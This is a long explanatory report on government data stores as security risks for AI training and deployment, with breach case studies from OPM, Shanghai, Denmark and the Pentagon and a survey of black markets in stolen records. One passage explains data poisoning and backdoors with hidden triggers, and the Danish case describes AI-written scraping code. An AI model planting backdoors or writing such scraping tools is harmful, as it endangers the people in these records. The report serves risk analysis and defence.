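# Centralized government data stores as a security risk for AI training and deployment

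## Government data stores and how AI systems use them

A centralized government data store is a collection of records that a government or its contractor keeps in one system, or in linked systems that one login can search. These stores hold tax files, hospital notes, police photographs and decades of laboratory measurements. Governments built most of them for ordinary administration, such as paying pensions or issuing passports. The United States and Britain now also want to train AI systems on some of these records and let AI systems consult others. Besides the older privacy concerns, this raises the security question of whether a large pooled store helps attackers steal AI models, corrupt what the models learn, or use AI against the people in the files.

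### What states collect

The simplest kind of government data store is the population register, a list of everyone who lives in a country, usually with their date of birth, address and identity number. Denmark and Estonia each use one to run many public services. The United States has no such register and uses Social Security numbers for some of the same purposes. The Social Security Administration, which pays federal pensions, keeps an earnings history for each of the more than 350 million numbers it has assigned, according to *Privacy under siege* (2025), a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings that draws on reporting in *The Atlantic*.

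The same commentary describes what other US agencies hold. The Treasury's payment system contains tax returns and home addresses. The Office of Personnel Management, the federal government's human resources department, stores background checks, bank details, medical information and biometric data on federal employees. The Department of Veterans Affairs keeps notes from therapy sessions. The FBI's face-recognition system covers more than 640 million photos, including driver's license and passport pictures as well as mug shots. Several agencies also buy location data from commercial brokers, so the government holds much more than the information people have submitted on forms.

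Some health stores exist for research. NIH (2026), the US medical research agency, reported in June 2026 that its All of Us program offered scientists data on more than 747,000 volunteers. The program had linked more than 535,000 whole genomes to nearly 482,000 electronic health records. Scientific stores with no personal data can be far bigger. NASA has over 150 petabytes (150 million gigabytes) of data from telescopes, satellites and landers. Theft of its satellite archive would embarrass NASA but hurt few people. Theft of genomes would be more serious because people can't change their genomes.

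### One database, linked databases and copies

A personnel office that keeps every civil servant's file in one system runs a single database, with one set of access rules and one group of administrators. With linked databases, each agency keeps its own records, and software passes queries and results between the databases.

One example is SAVE, the Systematic Alien Verification for Entitlements program, which the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) uses to check citizenship and immigration status. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, described how it works in *League of Women Voters v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (2026). For nearly four decades, officials generally looked up one person at a time by immigration number, and SAVE searched mainly DHS's own files. In 2025 DHS connected it to Social Security records and allowed bulk queries. A state election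 office can now upload a list of voters with names, birth dates and full or partial Social Security numbers. DHS forwards the list to the Social Security Administration, which compares it with its records and returns a match or mismatch for each field, along with indicators for whether the person is a citizen, foreign-born or dead. The election office can download the results for everyone on the list as one file.

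Neither agency hands over its database, but when an election office supplies only part of a Social Security number and the Social Security Administration finds a match, the Administration sends the full nine digits to DHS for DHS's records.

In the remaining arrangement, an agency copies records to a cloud service, meaning rented computers in a commercial data center, so that analysts or AI developers can work on them. The copy has its own passwords, administrators and settings, so a careless administrator can leave it open to the internet while the original stays well guarded. Security specialists call this an exposure, meaning that someone could read the records without permission, whether or not anyone has. In a breach, someone without permission obtains or alters records. An insider is a person with legitimate access who misuses it, and defenses against outsiders don't help much against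 insiders.

### Where the records meet AI

An AI model is a very long calculation, and its weights are the numbers in that calculation. Training starts with more or less arbitrary weights, runs an example through the model, measures the error in the output and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error, then repeats this over an enormous number of examples. Everything the model has learned is in the weights; it keeps no separate copy of its training data. The weights are stored as a file. Trinity Large, a model from the American company Arcee AI, has 400 billion weights, according to the Department of Energy (2026). At two bytes each, a common format, they take up about 800 gigabytes, which fits on a single disk. Anyone who copies the file can run the model without having paid to train it.

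State records can enter this process at several points. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, developers train a model on a huge general collection of text or other data. In fine-tuning, they train an existing model further on a smaller, specialized set. Both stages change the model's weights, and the model may retain some training records in a form that people can later recover, which researchers call memorization. Governments were already using their records to train software on a smaller scale before the current wave of AI. According to Brookings, the US standards agency NIST gave other agencies a database of tattoo images for training software to recognize tattoos associated with gangs.

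In retrieval, the model looks up documents in a store while it answers, and its weights do not change. For example, an assistant in a benefits office might fetch a claimant's file and summarize it for the caseworker. The record stays in the store, and the risk depends on who can question the assistant and how much of the file it will repeat. An AI agent is a model that plans and carries out many steps with software tools, with little or no human direction, so it needs its own login, perhaps with permission to change records. Someone who misleads an agent can then do roughly what a dishonest insider could.

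The US Department of Energy (DOE) announced the Genesis-Science-1 model with Arcee in August 2026. The department invited laboratories, universities and companies to contribute scientific text and code for pretraining, and expert demonstrations and annotated tasks for later stages of training. When the model is used as an agent, the department plans to have researchers approve decisions on safety, security and publication, and to have the system log its prompts and tool calls. The department says the model will not have "blanket access to DOE systems".

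Government agencies already use AI routinely. *VA inventory report reveals 367 AI systems operating in healthcare* (Oliverio, 2026) covers systems at the Department of Veterans Affairs that range from clinical tools to software that helps process benefits.

### Three properties and three fears

Security specialists usually judge a system by three properties: confidentiality (only people with permission can read the data), integrity (nobody has altered the data without permission) and availability (the data is there when someone needs it). The US Privacy Act of 1974 required agencies to safeguard the confidentiality of their records and protect against threats to their integrity, and later federal law on information security added availability.

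Theft is the concern most directly tied to confidentiality. A thief may want the records themselves or the weights of a model that a government or its contractor has trained. Two ways that a store of records could help someone steal a model seem plausible, though both are inferences at this point. The model and the data may share computers and administrators, so access to one could give access to the other. Personnel files could also show a foreign intelligence service who looks after the weights and which of those people have debts.

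Data poisoning is an attack on integrity in which someone plants or alters training data so that the trained model misbehaves. A subtler version installs a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a trigger the attacker chose. A model with a backdoor can pass ordinary tests, so people worry about a single official store supplying training data to many models.

The last concern is misuse by attackers who have AI themselves. They might use agents to break in, or use a model to match nameless records in stolen files to named people (deanonymization). These attacks mainly threaten confidentiality, but an intruder's agent could also change records or delete them, which would make them unavailable. Accidents threaten availability too. In *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funking*, Wilkinson (2026) noted that system failures, some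 caused by aging systems, had disrupted travel, banking and work across the United States that autumn. When a store goes down, offices that have come to depend on AI assistants will lose the assistants along with the records.

### The Genesis Mission

The United States has the largest public plan to pool government data for AI. The White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), an executive order President Trump issued on November 24, directs the Secretary of Energy to build a platform that joins federal supercomputers, AI tools and scientific datasets. The platform's stated purpose is to train scientific foundation models, which are large general models that others can adapt, and to create AI agents that test hypotheses and automate research. The order also requires security measures, including user vetting, tracking of where data came from, and uniform cybersecurity standards for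 outside collaborators. The Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2025) describes the platform as connecting supercomputers, experimental facilities, AI systems and datasets, so it is better understood as a set of linked systems than as one giant database.

In July 2026 the Trump administration announced commitments of more than $5 billion from more than 15 agencies for the Genesis Mission. Most of the data listed in the White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) does not concern private individuals. It includes telescope images, mineral surveys, materials tests and measurements from the nuclear weapons program, and some of it is highly secret. The list also includes data about people. The Department of Veterans Affairs is to combine its electronic health records with genomes from its Million Veteran Program and train models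 on the combined data to detect disease early. The health department is to supply childhood cancer data for model training on the Energy Department's supercomputers, and to open its long-running health studies for work on chronic disease.

Progress on the Genesis Mission has been more modest. The administration had 297 projects in its first-year cohort by October, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). In late November Darío Gil, the Energy Department official who directs the mission, told Wilkinson that making existing datasets usable for AI still required "a huge amount of effort". The platform had been unveiled, and industry partners had pledged $2.5 billion in computing, model access and other support, but Congress had not yet passed a 2027 budget for the mission. Both chambers had rejected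 a White House request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum office, and a Senate draft capped Genesis work at about $468 million.

The Department of Energy plans to publish the weights of Genesis-Science-1, so no one would need to steal them. Publication makes the other risks more serious, because the department cannot recall a memorized record or a backdoor once the weights are public. Department materials enter training only after a release review, according to Arcee AI (2026). Outside contributions go through a five-step review by the department and its partners. They consider whether the material suits the science, who holds the rights to it and how they want it handled, whether experts and tests are available to judge it, and whether it is technically compatible with the rest of the system, and then make a final selection. No step is named as a check for planted data,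 although the technical step may include one.

### The UK National Data Library

Britain's plan is smaller and more concerned with public services. The UK government's *National Data Library* (2026), a January progress update, put the budget at over £100 million and described five pilot projects. One would connect data on earnings, benefits and energy use to find households that need help with their bills. Another would join up information on people with long-term health conditions so that they don't have to explain their situation to each service. A third concerns adult social care. These three involve records about people or the services they use, and the government presents them as data sharing and does not mention training a model. The other two explicitly involve AI and use impersonal data. One covers legal texts from the National Archives, which the government wants to make easy for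 AI systems to use, and the other covers weather and climate data from the Met Office.

Other parts of the British plans also combine personal data with AI computing. The government pairs its Isambard AI supercomputer with the Genomics England Research Environment, a secure cloud platform where approved researchers analyze the national genome collection. This is meant to let them run advanced models on large health datasets without taking the data away. A separate Health Data Research Service, with up to £600 million from the government and the Wellcome Trust, is to become a "secure single access point" to regional and national health data. Under the January timetable, it would begin delivery by December 2026 and become fully operational in December 2030. The government finished the library's exploratory phase in January and promised further details that spring.

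### Linking Americans' personal records

The US government has also been connecting its records about people, mostly for non-scientific purposes. On March 20, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14243, the White House's *Stopping Waste, Fraud, and Abuse by Eliminating Information Silos* (2025), which told agency heads to give federal officials full access to unclassified records and to allow agencies to share and consolidate them. According to the accompanying fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Eliminates Information Silos* (2025), the access extends to data from state programs that receive federal money.

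The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting team that Elon Musk led, did much of the early work. Its staff sought access to systems at the Treasury, the Social Security Administration, the personnel office and several other departments. A whistleblower alleged to congressional Democrats that DOGE staff carried backpacks full of laptops, each with access to a different agency's systems, and were using them to combine databases. A White House spokesman confirmed to *The Atlantic* that DOGE was combining data across agencies. Brookings counted at least 12 Privacy Act lawsuits by June 2025, and warned that one merged database would make a single large target for hackers.

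SAVE has the clearest public record of any part of this effort. On June 22, 2026, federal judge Sparkle Sooknanan ruled that the administration had broken the law in creating the new system, according to CBS News' *Judge blocks Trump administration's overhauled database of Americans' personal information* (2026). The D.C. Circuit refused to suspend that ruling on September 4. Later that month the Supreme Court suspended it by a 6–3 vote, so the system can operate during the appeal, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court allows Trump administration to use SAVE database* (2026). NPR's *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* (2026) reports that states had run tens of millions of voter records through SAVE before the June ruling, and that it had wrongly flagged some eligible voters as possible noncitizens.

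SAVE compares fields in one record with fields in another, which does not require an AI model. It affects AI indirectly, because linked files with a common identifier are easier to train on and easier for an agent to search, and an error in one agency's records now spreads to others.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Breach reports show that someone got into a particular store and, where investigators had good logs, how they did it and what they took. These reports can't be used to estimate how likely a breach is for stores in general, because many intrusions go unnoticed or unannounced. Journalists and researchers who watch black markets see which records are on sale and at what price. These listings are good evidence of a leak somewhere, but sellers' claims about the source are unreliable. Investigations of AI-assisted intrusions provide the closest evidence of the third fear in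 practice. The investigator is often the company that made the AI, which can see little beyond what happened on its own service.

Controlled experiments can establish cause and effect, for example whether a few planted documents change a model's behavior or whether a model will recite a training record. Because researchers choose the models and data, the results show what is possible, but how often it would happen with a real tax file remains a guess. Threat models are structured estimates of who could steal what, and with how much effort. They can cover events nobody has observed yet, but they rely heavily on expert judgment. Comparisons of centralized and divided data stores address the policy question most directly, but governments seldom run the same records under both designs, so these comparisons rely on reasoning and on evidence from countries that differ in many other ways.

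## Case reports: how large government databases were breached

The fullest accounts of how attackers get into government databases come from actual breaches. In the best-documented cases, investigators have traced the intruder from the first login to detection. In others, the public has only a seller's advertisement, a few remarks from unnamed officials, or contradictory statements from the two sides.

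### The US personnel office, 2014–2015

In 2014 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) kept files on federal employees and ran most of the US government's background checks for security clearances. Applicants for a clearance fill in a form of more than 100 pages about their relatives, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and past addresses.

The House Oversight Committee's staff reconstructed the breach of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) in a 2016 report. In March 2014 a government cybersecurity team warned OPM that data was leaving its network. OPM's staff watched the intruder for about two months and forced them out in late May. The clean-up missed a second intruder, who had logged in on May 7 with the credentials of a contractor that carried out background checks for the agency. The second intruder copied background files that summer, personnel records in December and fingerprints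 the following March. OPM's staff noticed on April 15, 2015, about eleven months after the second intruder logged in, when they spotted traffic to a web address made to look like one of the agency's own.

OPM confirmed that the thieves had taken background files on 21.5 million people, including 1.8 million spouses and others who were not applicants themselves, and personnel records on 4.2 million. Since 3.6 million people appeared in both sets, the total was 22.1 million. OPM first said the thieves had taken 1.1 million sets of fingerprints and later raised the figure to 5.6 million.

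Weak security was fairly clearly the cause. OPM required only a password for most remote logins, and in late 2014 its inspector general reported that 11 of its major systems were running without a valid security authorization. The attackers' identity is less certain. American officials blamed hackers working for China, and Whittaker (2026), in *What can we learn from the data breaches of FBI and Pentagon*, still calls them "suspected Chinese hackers". China's government denied it. As far as is publicly known, nobody has offered the files for sale, which fits espionage better than ordinary crime.

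### The Shanghai police database, 2022

At the end of June 2022, someone using the name ChinaDan advertised a database on a hacking forum for 10 bitcoin, then about $200,000. The seller said it came from the Shanghai police and contained more than 23 terabytes of data on a billion Chinese citizens, along with several billion case records. The advertisement included a free sample of 750,000 records.

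Reporters at *The Wall Street Journal*, *The New York Times* and CNN phoned people who appeared in the sample. Several confirmed details that would have been hard to get elsewhere, such as what they had reported to the police, which is good evidence that the records were genuine and came from police files. The evidence for the claim of a billion people is much weaker. Shanghai has about 25 million residents, so the figure could be right only if the city's police also held records on most of the country. The seller chose which sample to give away, and a few dozen phone calls can't show how many other records exist or how many of them are duplicates.

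Whoever took the data seems to have entered through a web page for managing the database. Security researchers who had scanned the internet for open databases told reporters that the page had been reachable without a password for more than a year. LeakIX, a service that records such exposures, had logged it from April 2021. In mid-June 2022, according to CNN, somebody wiped the database and left a ransom note demanding 10 bitcoin, the same price as in the later advertisement.

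China's government never publicly confirmed or denied the breach, and censors removed discussion of it from social media, so outsiders cannot tell how many people had used the open page before the seller did. A security researcher told CNN they had found the data months earlier, so at least one other person had found it.

### Denmark's population register, 2026

Denmark's Central Person Register (CPR) gives every resident a ten-digit number that they keep for life and use for health care, banking and government services. The register holds about 11 million records for a country of about six million, because it also covers people who have died or moved abroad. Private companies and associations can get access for purposes such as checking a customer's address.

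The CPR register's administrators announced a breach on October 5, 2026. According to CPR-kontoret's *Omfattende uautoriseret adgang til borgeres CPR-oplysninger* (2026), intruders had misused a Danish company's lawful access to obtain the names, addresses and CPR numbers of about 8.8 million people. They did not get the names and addresses of people who had registered for special protection.

The company was Pays, an IT firm in Odense with two employees. Its owner, Sophie Laursen, confirmed the misuse in an email to the broadcaster TV 2, according to the Danish newspaper B.T.'s *Den fynske it-virksomhed Pays er blevet udnyttet i CPR-sagen* (2026). An anonymous person told another newspaper, Politiken, that they had done it with the leaked password of a former Pays employee and that it had not been especially difficult. Politiken examined the leaked data and found at least three Pays accounts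 with the password "123456", including the administrator's.

‘A deeply serious incident’ (Constantin, 2026) reports, from an official briefing, that the firm's account made well over 14 million look-ups in ten days, of which 8.8 million returned a record. That is an average of at least 16 look-ups a second. By the end, the intruder had about 80 percent of the register.

According to *Data breach at Denmark’s national population register exposes 8.8 million people* (Martin, 2026), Denmark's data protection agency described a very large number of automated searches meant to identify valid CPR numbers. The hit rate was a little under 63 percent. A CPR number is six digits for the date of birth followed by four more, which allows about 365 million possible numbers. Only about 3 in 100 of these belong to anyone in the register, so the program must have had some way of narrowing its guesses.

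Under the ministry's terms, a company may look up only a defined group of people it has already identified individually. The software evidently did not enforce this, since it let a two-person firm look up strangers millions of times. No alarm went off, and the register's staff noticed the activity only because companies pay for each look-up. On the evening of Friday, October 2, they went to bill Pays for September and saw an enormous sum. Jæger's *Nye detaljer i CPR-drama* (2026) reported that the intruder had access for 21 days and 17 hours from September 10 but seems to have stopped using it on September 20, 12 days before the staff noticed. According to B.T.'s *Misbrug af CPR-adgang stod på i ti dage* (2026), the minister responsible, Christina Egelund, admitted that the safeguards around this kind of access had not been solid enough.

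The case also has the clearest report of AI-written code being used to attack a national register. The self-described hacker told Politiken that AI had written the program that collected the records, and that any model released in the past year could have done the same. Politiken gave the program, which is more than 40,000 characters long, to two experts, who agreed that AI had written it. According to B.T.'s *Medie* (2026), the program collected 8,749,975 numbers, which matches the official figure of 8.8 million. Because of a bug, it searched for people born in 1877 instead of 1977, so the material the hacker shared with Politiken includes no one born in 1977. The register's logs should show the same gap if this program is the one that ran.

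The experts' opinion makes it likely that AI wrote the code. It is harder to judge how much difference this made. The hacker said the password came from an old leak, and a competent programmer could have written a program to send repeated queries long before language models existed. But the hacker also denied having strong technical skills. If that is true, AI let someone who could not have written the tool alone copy most of a national register. Nobody has publicly tested the boast about "any" recent model.

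The register had a second breach in November. According to B.T.'s *Hjemmeboende 18-årig sigtes for ulovligt at hente 11.000 CPR-numre* (2026), officials discovered on Monday, November 23 that someone had obtained the CPR numbers of 11,000 people. The ministry said that look-up monitoring introduced after the first breach had stopped the activity. On November 24, police charged an 18-year-old living south of Aarhus, then released him while they examined his computers and phone. The charge concerns the November look-ups, and the article does not give his response.

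At September's pace, 11,000 successful look-ups would have taken about 18 minutes. The November intruder may have worked more slowly or wanted fewer records, so the comparison is imperfect. But both incidents involved the same register, less than three months apart, and the loss was about 800 times smaller in November, when someone was watching.

### The Pentagon's personnel records, 2025–2026

The Defense Manpower Data Center is one of the Pentagon's main stores of personnel records. It holds more than 60 million records on troops, civilian employees, contractors, retirees, veterans and family members. In September 2026 a defense official confirmed that a small number of unauthorized users had accessed one of its systems between October 2025 and July 2026, according to ABC News' *Pentagon breach exposed sensitive data on nearly 3 million people* (2026). The breach affected 2.76 million living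 people and 294,000 who had died.

Federal News Network's *More than 3 million people affected by military data breach* (2026) reported that the stolen data included names, dates of birth, Social Security numbers and job specialties. Anyone can learn that a named person served in the military, but a list of what three million people did there would let a foreign intelligence service pick out whom to approach.

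The intruders got in through a flaw in a file-sharing system. Their access ended on July 16, according to *Pentagon personnel database breach exposes personal data of millions* (Cluley, 2026). The files on the system were unencrypted. Whittaker noted that organizations often use such tools to send large batches of records and then forget to delete them. That would explain why someone who retired from the Air Force in the early 2000s received a notice. It might also explain why the thieves got records on three million people from a center with 60 million records. They seem to have reached the files waiting in the transfer system rather than the databases behind it, although Whittaker warned that the true total may be larger.

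Nobody has publicly identified the intruders. The Pentagon says it has found no evidence of misuse, but this is weak reassurance. Criminals have stolen Social Security numbers from many places, so fraud victims can rarely tell which theft was responsible, and a spy agency would not use the data to open credit cards. The causes are also in dispute. Terrill (2026) reported in *Pentagon ignored cybersecurity flaws before data breach, Marines’ lawsuit says* that two Marines filed a class action in October alleging that the Pentagon ignored known security flaws. No court has ruled on the allegation.

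### The FBI's staff files and crime database, 2026

The theft of the FBI's personnel data became public because the thieves announced it. In September 2026 ShinyHunters, a hacking group that usually steals for money, claimed to have taken data on almost all FBI agents and on applicants. According to Whittaker, the group had broken into a server running Oracle's PeopleSoft, a widely used human resources program. The stolen data included job assignments, some in counterespionage and foreign surveillance, and details of blood and urine samples. The hackers said they also had psychiatric assessments.

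The FBI did not confirm every item. It told employees that the affected system was its unclassified jobs website and that they should be wary of suspicious calls. ABC News reported that the FBI was assuming the hackers had the personal information of everyone at the 38,000-person agency. Reports conflict on what the hackers planned to do. ABC's sources said they had threatened to publish names, home addresses and Social Security numbers, while Whittaker reported their statement that they were not extorting anyone and would not publish the data. Police later arrested several people in the investigation.

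Two months later, there were reports of a breach at the National Crime Information Center (NCIC), the FBI database that local, state and federal police use to share information about wanted people, missing people and outstanding warrants. The NCIC serves thousands of separate police forces, and a single login can search it. Unnamed sources told CNN and the Associated Press that the attack took place on Thursday, November 19, according to *FBI reportedly facing second data breach involving National Crime Information Center* (Greig, 2026). President Trump told Fox News that he had been briefed and that "it's not good", and added that the public might gain access to investigative files about him.

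The FBI did not answer Greig's questions, and its director, Kash Patel, declined to give details on November 24 because the investigation was active (Starks, 2026, *Patel mum on FBI crime info database hack, citing ongoing investigation*). The remarks by Patel and the president make it very likely that something happened, but they do not show how the attackers got in, whether they copied anything, or whether they changed a warrant, which in a police database could be worse than copying data.

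### Senegal's identity card agency, 2026

In February 2026 Senegal's Directorate of File Automation, which produces national identity cards and passports, suspended its services after a cyberattack. A ransomware group called Green Blood Group claimed to have stolen a very large amount of data, including citizens' records and biometrics, and posted samples. The directorate acknowledged the incident but told citizens that their personal data was intact.

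Both statements could be true, although the public has taken them as contradictory. An attacker can copy every record in a database without harming its integrity, so the directorate's assurance doesn't rule out theft. The attackers also circulated an email, apparently from the Malaysian company that supplies the cards, about a January break-in at two of the agency's servers and the theft of card-production data. If the email is genuine, it supports the attackers' claim that they stole data. But they wanted a ransom, so they had a reason to make the theft look as large as possible.

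### A copy of America's Social Security records, 2025

The Social Security case may be the most relevant one for AI because it began with officials copying records to work on them elsewhere, though no one has shown that any data was stolen. In August 2025 Charles Borges, then the Social Security Administration's chief data officer, filed a whistleblower complaint alleging that members of DOGE, the cost-cutting team, had arranged to put a live copy of the agency's master file of Social Security numbers in a cloud environment without independent security oversight. The file covers more than 300 million people and contains the details they give when applying for a number, including their place of birth and parents' names.

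The agency replied that the data sat in an environment it had long used, isolated from the internet, and that it knew of no compromise. Borges did not claim to know of one either. That September, Democratic staff on a Senate committee reported that an internal assessment had put the chance of a catastrophic breach as high as 65 percent. That number is a judgment about a poorly controlled copy, not a measured frequency.

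In January 2026 the Justice Department corrected its earlier statements in a lawsuit that unions had brought over DOGE's access. It told the court that in March 2025 DOGE staff had shared data through Cloudflare, an outside company whose servers the agency had not approved for its records. The agency could not determine exactly what they had shared or whether it was still on those servers. This incident is separate from the copy that Borges described, though people often confuse the two.

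This admission is probably reliable in what it covers, because the Justice Department made it against its own side's interest. It shows that the records were exposed, but it is not known whether anyone read them without permission. That may stay unknown, because the data was on an outside server and there is no full record of what went there.

### How the intruders got in

In cases where the way in is reasonably well documented, attackers mostly went around the central database's own defenses. At OPM and in Denmark, they used an outside firm's valid login. In Shanghai they appear to have used a management page with no password, and at the Pentagon a file-transfer tool. The FBI case is closest to an exception because the server ran the human resources system itself, but it too was reachable from the internet.

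Dray Agha of the security company Huntress told Martin that the Danish breach demonstrated "the inherent risk of highly centralized national databases" when companies have direct access. The companies' access mattered more than the centralization, because the password of a former employee at a two-person firm would have been useless against a central register with no outside users. But governments build central stores so that many people can use them, and a population register that no bank, hospital or town hall could query would be of little use. More useful stores tend to have more logins, and an attacker needs to compromise only the weakest one.

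Centralization clearly determined how many records were lost. One login reached 80 percent of Denmark's register, and one contractor's password led to the records of 22 million Americans. The Pentagon lost the equivalent of about 5 percent of the records in its central system, which suggests that an attacker who reaches only a side system can be limited to the records stored there.

Detection was slow in every case except Denmark's September breach. OPM took eleven months, the Pentagon took nine, and the Shanghai page stayed open for at least fourteen. Denmark took about three weeks, and that was luck, because the register charges for each look-up and the intruder's look-ups raised the bill. An intruder looking up only a thousand carefully chosen people would have added very little to it.

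Query volume will also become a less reliable warning sign as agencies adopt AI. Sixteen queries a second from a two-person firm is clearly abnormal, but an AI agent checking benefit claims might routinely work at that speed. Agencies would then have to judge whether the queries make sense for the agent's task, which is harder than counting them.

Investigators have not reported a stolen AI model or planted training data in any of these cases. The intruders mostly copied records about people, and the only reported destruction was the wiped Shanghai database. This is some evidence of what attackers have wanted so far, but poor evidence that they left the records unchanged. Copying millions of files shows up in network traffic and bills, while changing fifty might be hard to detect without comparing the database with an older copy.

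### What the reports leave out

Case reports cover only breaches that someone detected and disclosed. The number of public reports in a year is roughly the number of databases multiplied by the share that attackers breach, the share of those breaches that anyone detects, and the share of detected breaches that become public. Only the resulting number of reports is visible. Suppose a country has 1,000 large government databases and its newspapers report ten breaches in a year. The annual risk for each database is 1 percent if every breach becomes public, but 5 percent if only one in five does.

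Nobody keeps a worldwide list of large government databases, so it is impossible to say how many went through the past decade without a breach. Martin mentions earlier population-scale breaches of registers in Argentina, Turkey, India and Israel. These breaches show that Denmark is not an isolated case, but Martin's list includes no registers that stayed safe, so it is little help in estimating how likely another register is to be breached.

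Detection times have the same problem. The figures of eleven months at OPM and nine at the Pentagon come from intrusions that were discovered. Intrusions that are still in progress or that ended unnoticed have no detection time, so the typical intrusion could last longer than these cases suggest.

Whether and how quickly governments disclose breaches depends heavily on the country. European law generally requires an organization to tell its data protection authority within 72 hours of learning of a serious breach, and Denmark's register staff did so two days after they noticed the bill. The Pentagon found its breach in July and sent notices in the weeks before October. China's government has said nothing about the Shanghai breach in more than four years. Comparing countries by reported breaches would therefore make Denmark look less secure than more secretive states.

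News coverage also biases the comparison between central and divided stores. Journalists write about the theft of eight million records but seldom about the theft of eight hundred from a town council, so a collection of famous breaches will consist mostly of big central databases, even if small ones are breached more often. These cases can show how much harm one breach of a central store can do, but not that pooling records makes a breach more likely. A fair test of that would have to count the small thefts too.

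The reported totals are uncertain. Sellers and extortionists have a reason to exaggerate, as the one-billion figure in the Shanghai case illustrates, and rows in a database often don't correspond to separate people. Breached agencies tend to undercount, at least at first. OPM's count of stolen fingerprints rose fivefold within months. The Danish figure is more trustworthy than most because the officials and the self-described hacker had opposite interests and arrived at it separately, the officials from their own records and the hacker from the program's output. For data now on sale in criminal markets, buyers and researchers usually have only the seller's figure.

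## Field observation: the black markets that resell government records

Many government records reach criminals without any break-in. A police officer or phone company employee looks someone up with their own login and sells the result to a stranger. Other insiders sell copies of whole tables, or sell a broker ongoing access to a system. The agency's logs show an authorized user making an ordinary query, so breach reports mostly miss this trade. Researchers and journalists learn about it by watching where sellers advertise, and they know most about the Chinese and Russian markets.

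### How the Chinese market gets its records

Much of what is known in English about the Chinese market comes from SpyCloud, an American security company that collects stolen data from criminal channels and sells businesses warnings about it. It benefits commercially if the market looks large and frightening. Its researchers read Chinese-language Telegram channels, collected advertisements and sample files, and looked at the search services that criminals run. This method shows what sellers offer, but seldom whether they can deliver it.

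Some of the advertisements recruit insiders for what sellers call "internal cooperation". One listed bank statements, call records, and contacts in the police and state banks among the most profitable kinds of access. It offered commission in cryptocurrency and coaching on how to avoid getting caught. In CyberWire's *The hidden cost of data hoarding* (2025), a sponsored podcast segment, SpyCloud's Aurora Johnson said that advertisements offered busy insiders up to 10,000 yuan a day, and in some cases 70,000. Johnson put the median Chinese income after tax at 33,000 yuan a year, or about $4,500. The daily figures are recruiters' promises, and nobody has published what insiders actually earn.

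Sellers also claim to have insiders at China's three big phone companies who can see which customers visit a chosen website. Marketing firms then match the phones to names and profiles, according to SpyCloud. Other data comes from phone apps that demand far more permissions than they need.

Chinese sellers hide where their data comes from because they prefer a source they can return to every day over one large stolen file. They label files by industry, such as finance or shopping, while sellers on Western forums usually boast about the victim by name. An agency may therefore never recognize its own records when they are on sale.

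### Social engineering databases

Many of these records end up in a social engineering database, or SGK (from the Chinese *shègōng kù*), which is a searchable collection of leaked personal records. Customers submit a phone number, name, email address or national ID number through an ordinary website or a Telegram bot and get back whatever the collection holds on that person. Sellers seem to wait a while after selling a dataset and then add it to their own SGK, according to SpyCloud's *Pantsless Data*. They can then earn money from the same records twice.

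Users who pay nothing usually get results with some details hidden. On many services, a fuller look-up is free or costs about a dollar. For a much higher price, the operator passes the request to an insider, who searches a system at work. Johnson told CyberWire that these insider look-ups may include face-recognition searches, a phone's location, call records, arrest records and social security data. *Pantsless Data* covered only the unpaid tiers, so there is little independent evidence of how good the insider look-ups are.

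These markets also expose officials. Some channel operators refuse to post anything about people in government jobs, but others post the bank account numbers and passwords of Communist Party members.

Victims' accounts give a rough check on the sellers' claims. *When Privacy Becomes a Weapon* (2026) reports interviews with 18 people in mainland China who had been doxxed, meaning someone had published their private details to invite harassment. One said that an ex-partner had contacts who could buy anyone's entire profile, including relatives' details, for a few thousand yuan. Another described sellers on the shopping site Taobao, some of whom claimed to have friends in the police.

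Few victims knew how their attacker had found them, so they were partly guessing. In most cases they thought the attacker was an ordinary person who had pieced together old posts, photos and usernames. They suspected the black market mainly when an attacker had something they could not find online, such as a home address or ID number. Eighteen interviews can't show how common this is, but they suggest that insider records matter most for details that are hardest to get elsewhere.

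### How big the market is

CyberWire's guests said SpyCloud follows hundreds of Chinese-language crime channels on Telegram, some with tens of thousands of accounts. Group-IB, another security company, studied sellers of marketing data and found one of the largest had about 5,000 subscribers in July 2025, while a newer one had 431. Some subscribers may be rival sellers, police officers or researchers rather than buyers. Chinese media have valued the whole black market in data at 100 to 150 billion yuan, but SpyCloud could not find the original source of that estimate.

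*Stayin' Alive* (Marjanov, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) is a more careful count by university researchers, covering stolen data of all kinds and in all languages. The researchers searched Telegram for keywords in 12 languages, followed links from criminal forums and known channels, and checked candidate channels by hand. Over a year they joined 1,521 channels and collected 14 million messages from about 252,000 users. Around half of the messages in recent years were in English, with Chinese and Spanish the next most common languages. Stolen databases and personal information together made up about a third of the offers they classified, and most of the rest were passwords and payment cards.

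The count probably understates insider look-ups, because operators pass requests to police officers in private conversations that researchers can't join. But the study found that repetition makes this market look larger than it is, since only 278,000 of the more than 1.3 million images the researchers downloaded were distinct.

The number of channels fell sharply after September 2024, when Telegram announced that it would give police some user data. Many communities survived by keeping a separate "gateway" channel, which holds no stolen data and links to the channel currently in use. When Telegram bans a channel, customers can find its replacement through the gateway.

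### A dataset that shrank on inspection

In January 2026 researchers found billions of Chinese records open to anyone on the internet. The news site Cybernews reported that the collection had 160 parts. SpyCloud obtained a copy and found worthwhile amounts of personal data in only 39 of them. It extracted the usable records and removed duplicates, which reduced the original 8.7 billion records to 6.38 billion.

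The number of people was smaller still. About 2.5 billion records contained a national ID number, but there were only 813 million different numbers. One part, with 866 million records, matched phone numbers to device numbers and gave a location and phone company for each. The compiler had also padded the data by decoding the birth date, gender and place of registration encoded in each Chinese ID number, and by adding zodiac signs.

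Even so, 813 million is about 58 percent of China's population, and it is a much better guide to the harm than 8.7 billion. The details are not confirmed, though, because SpyCloud did not report checking them with the people listed, which journalists had done with the Shanghai police sample.

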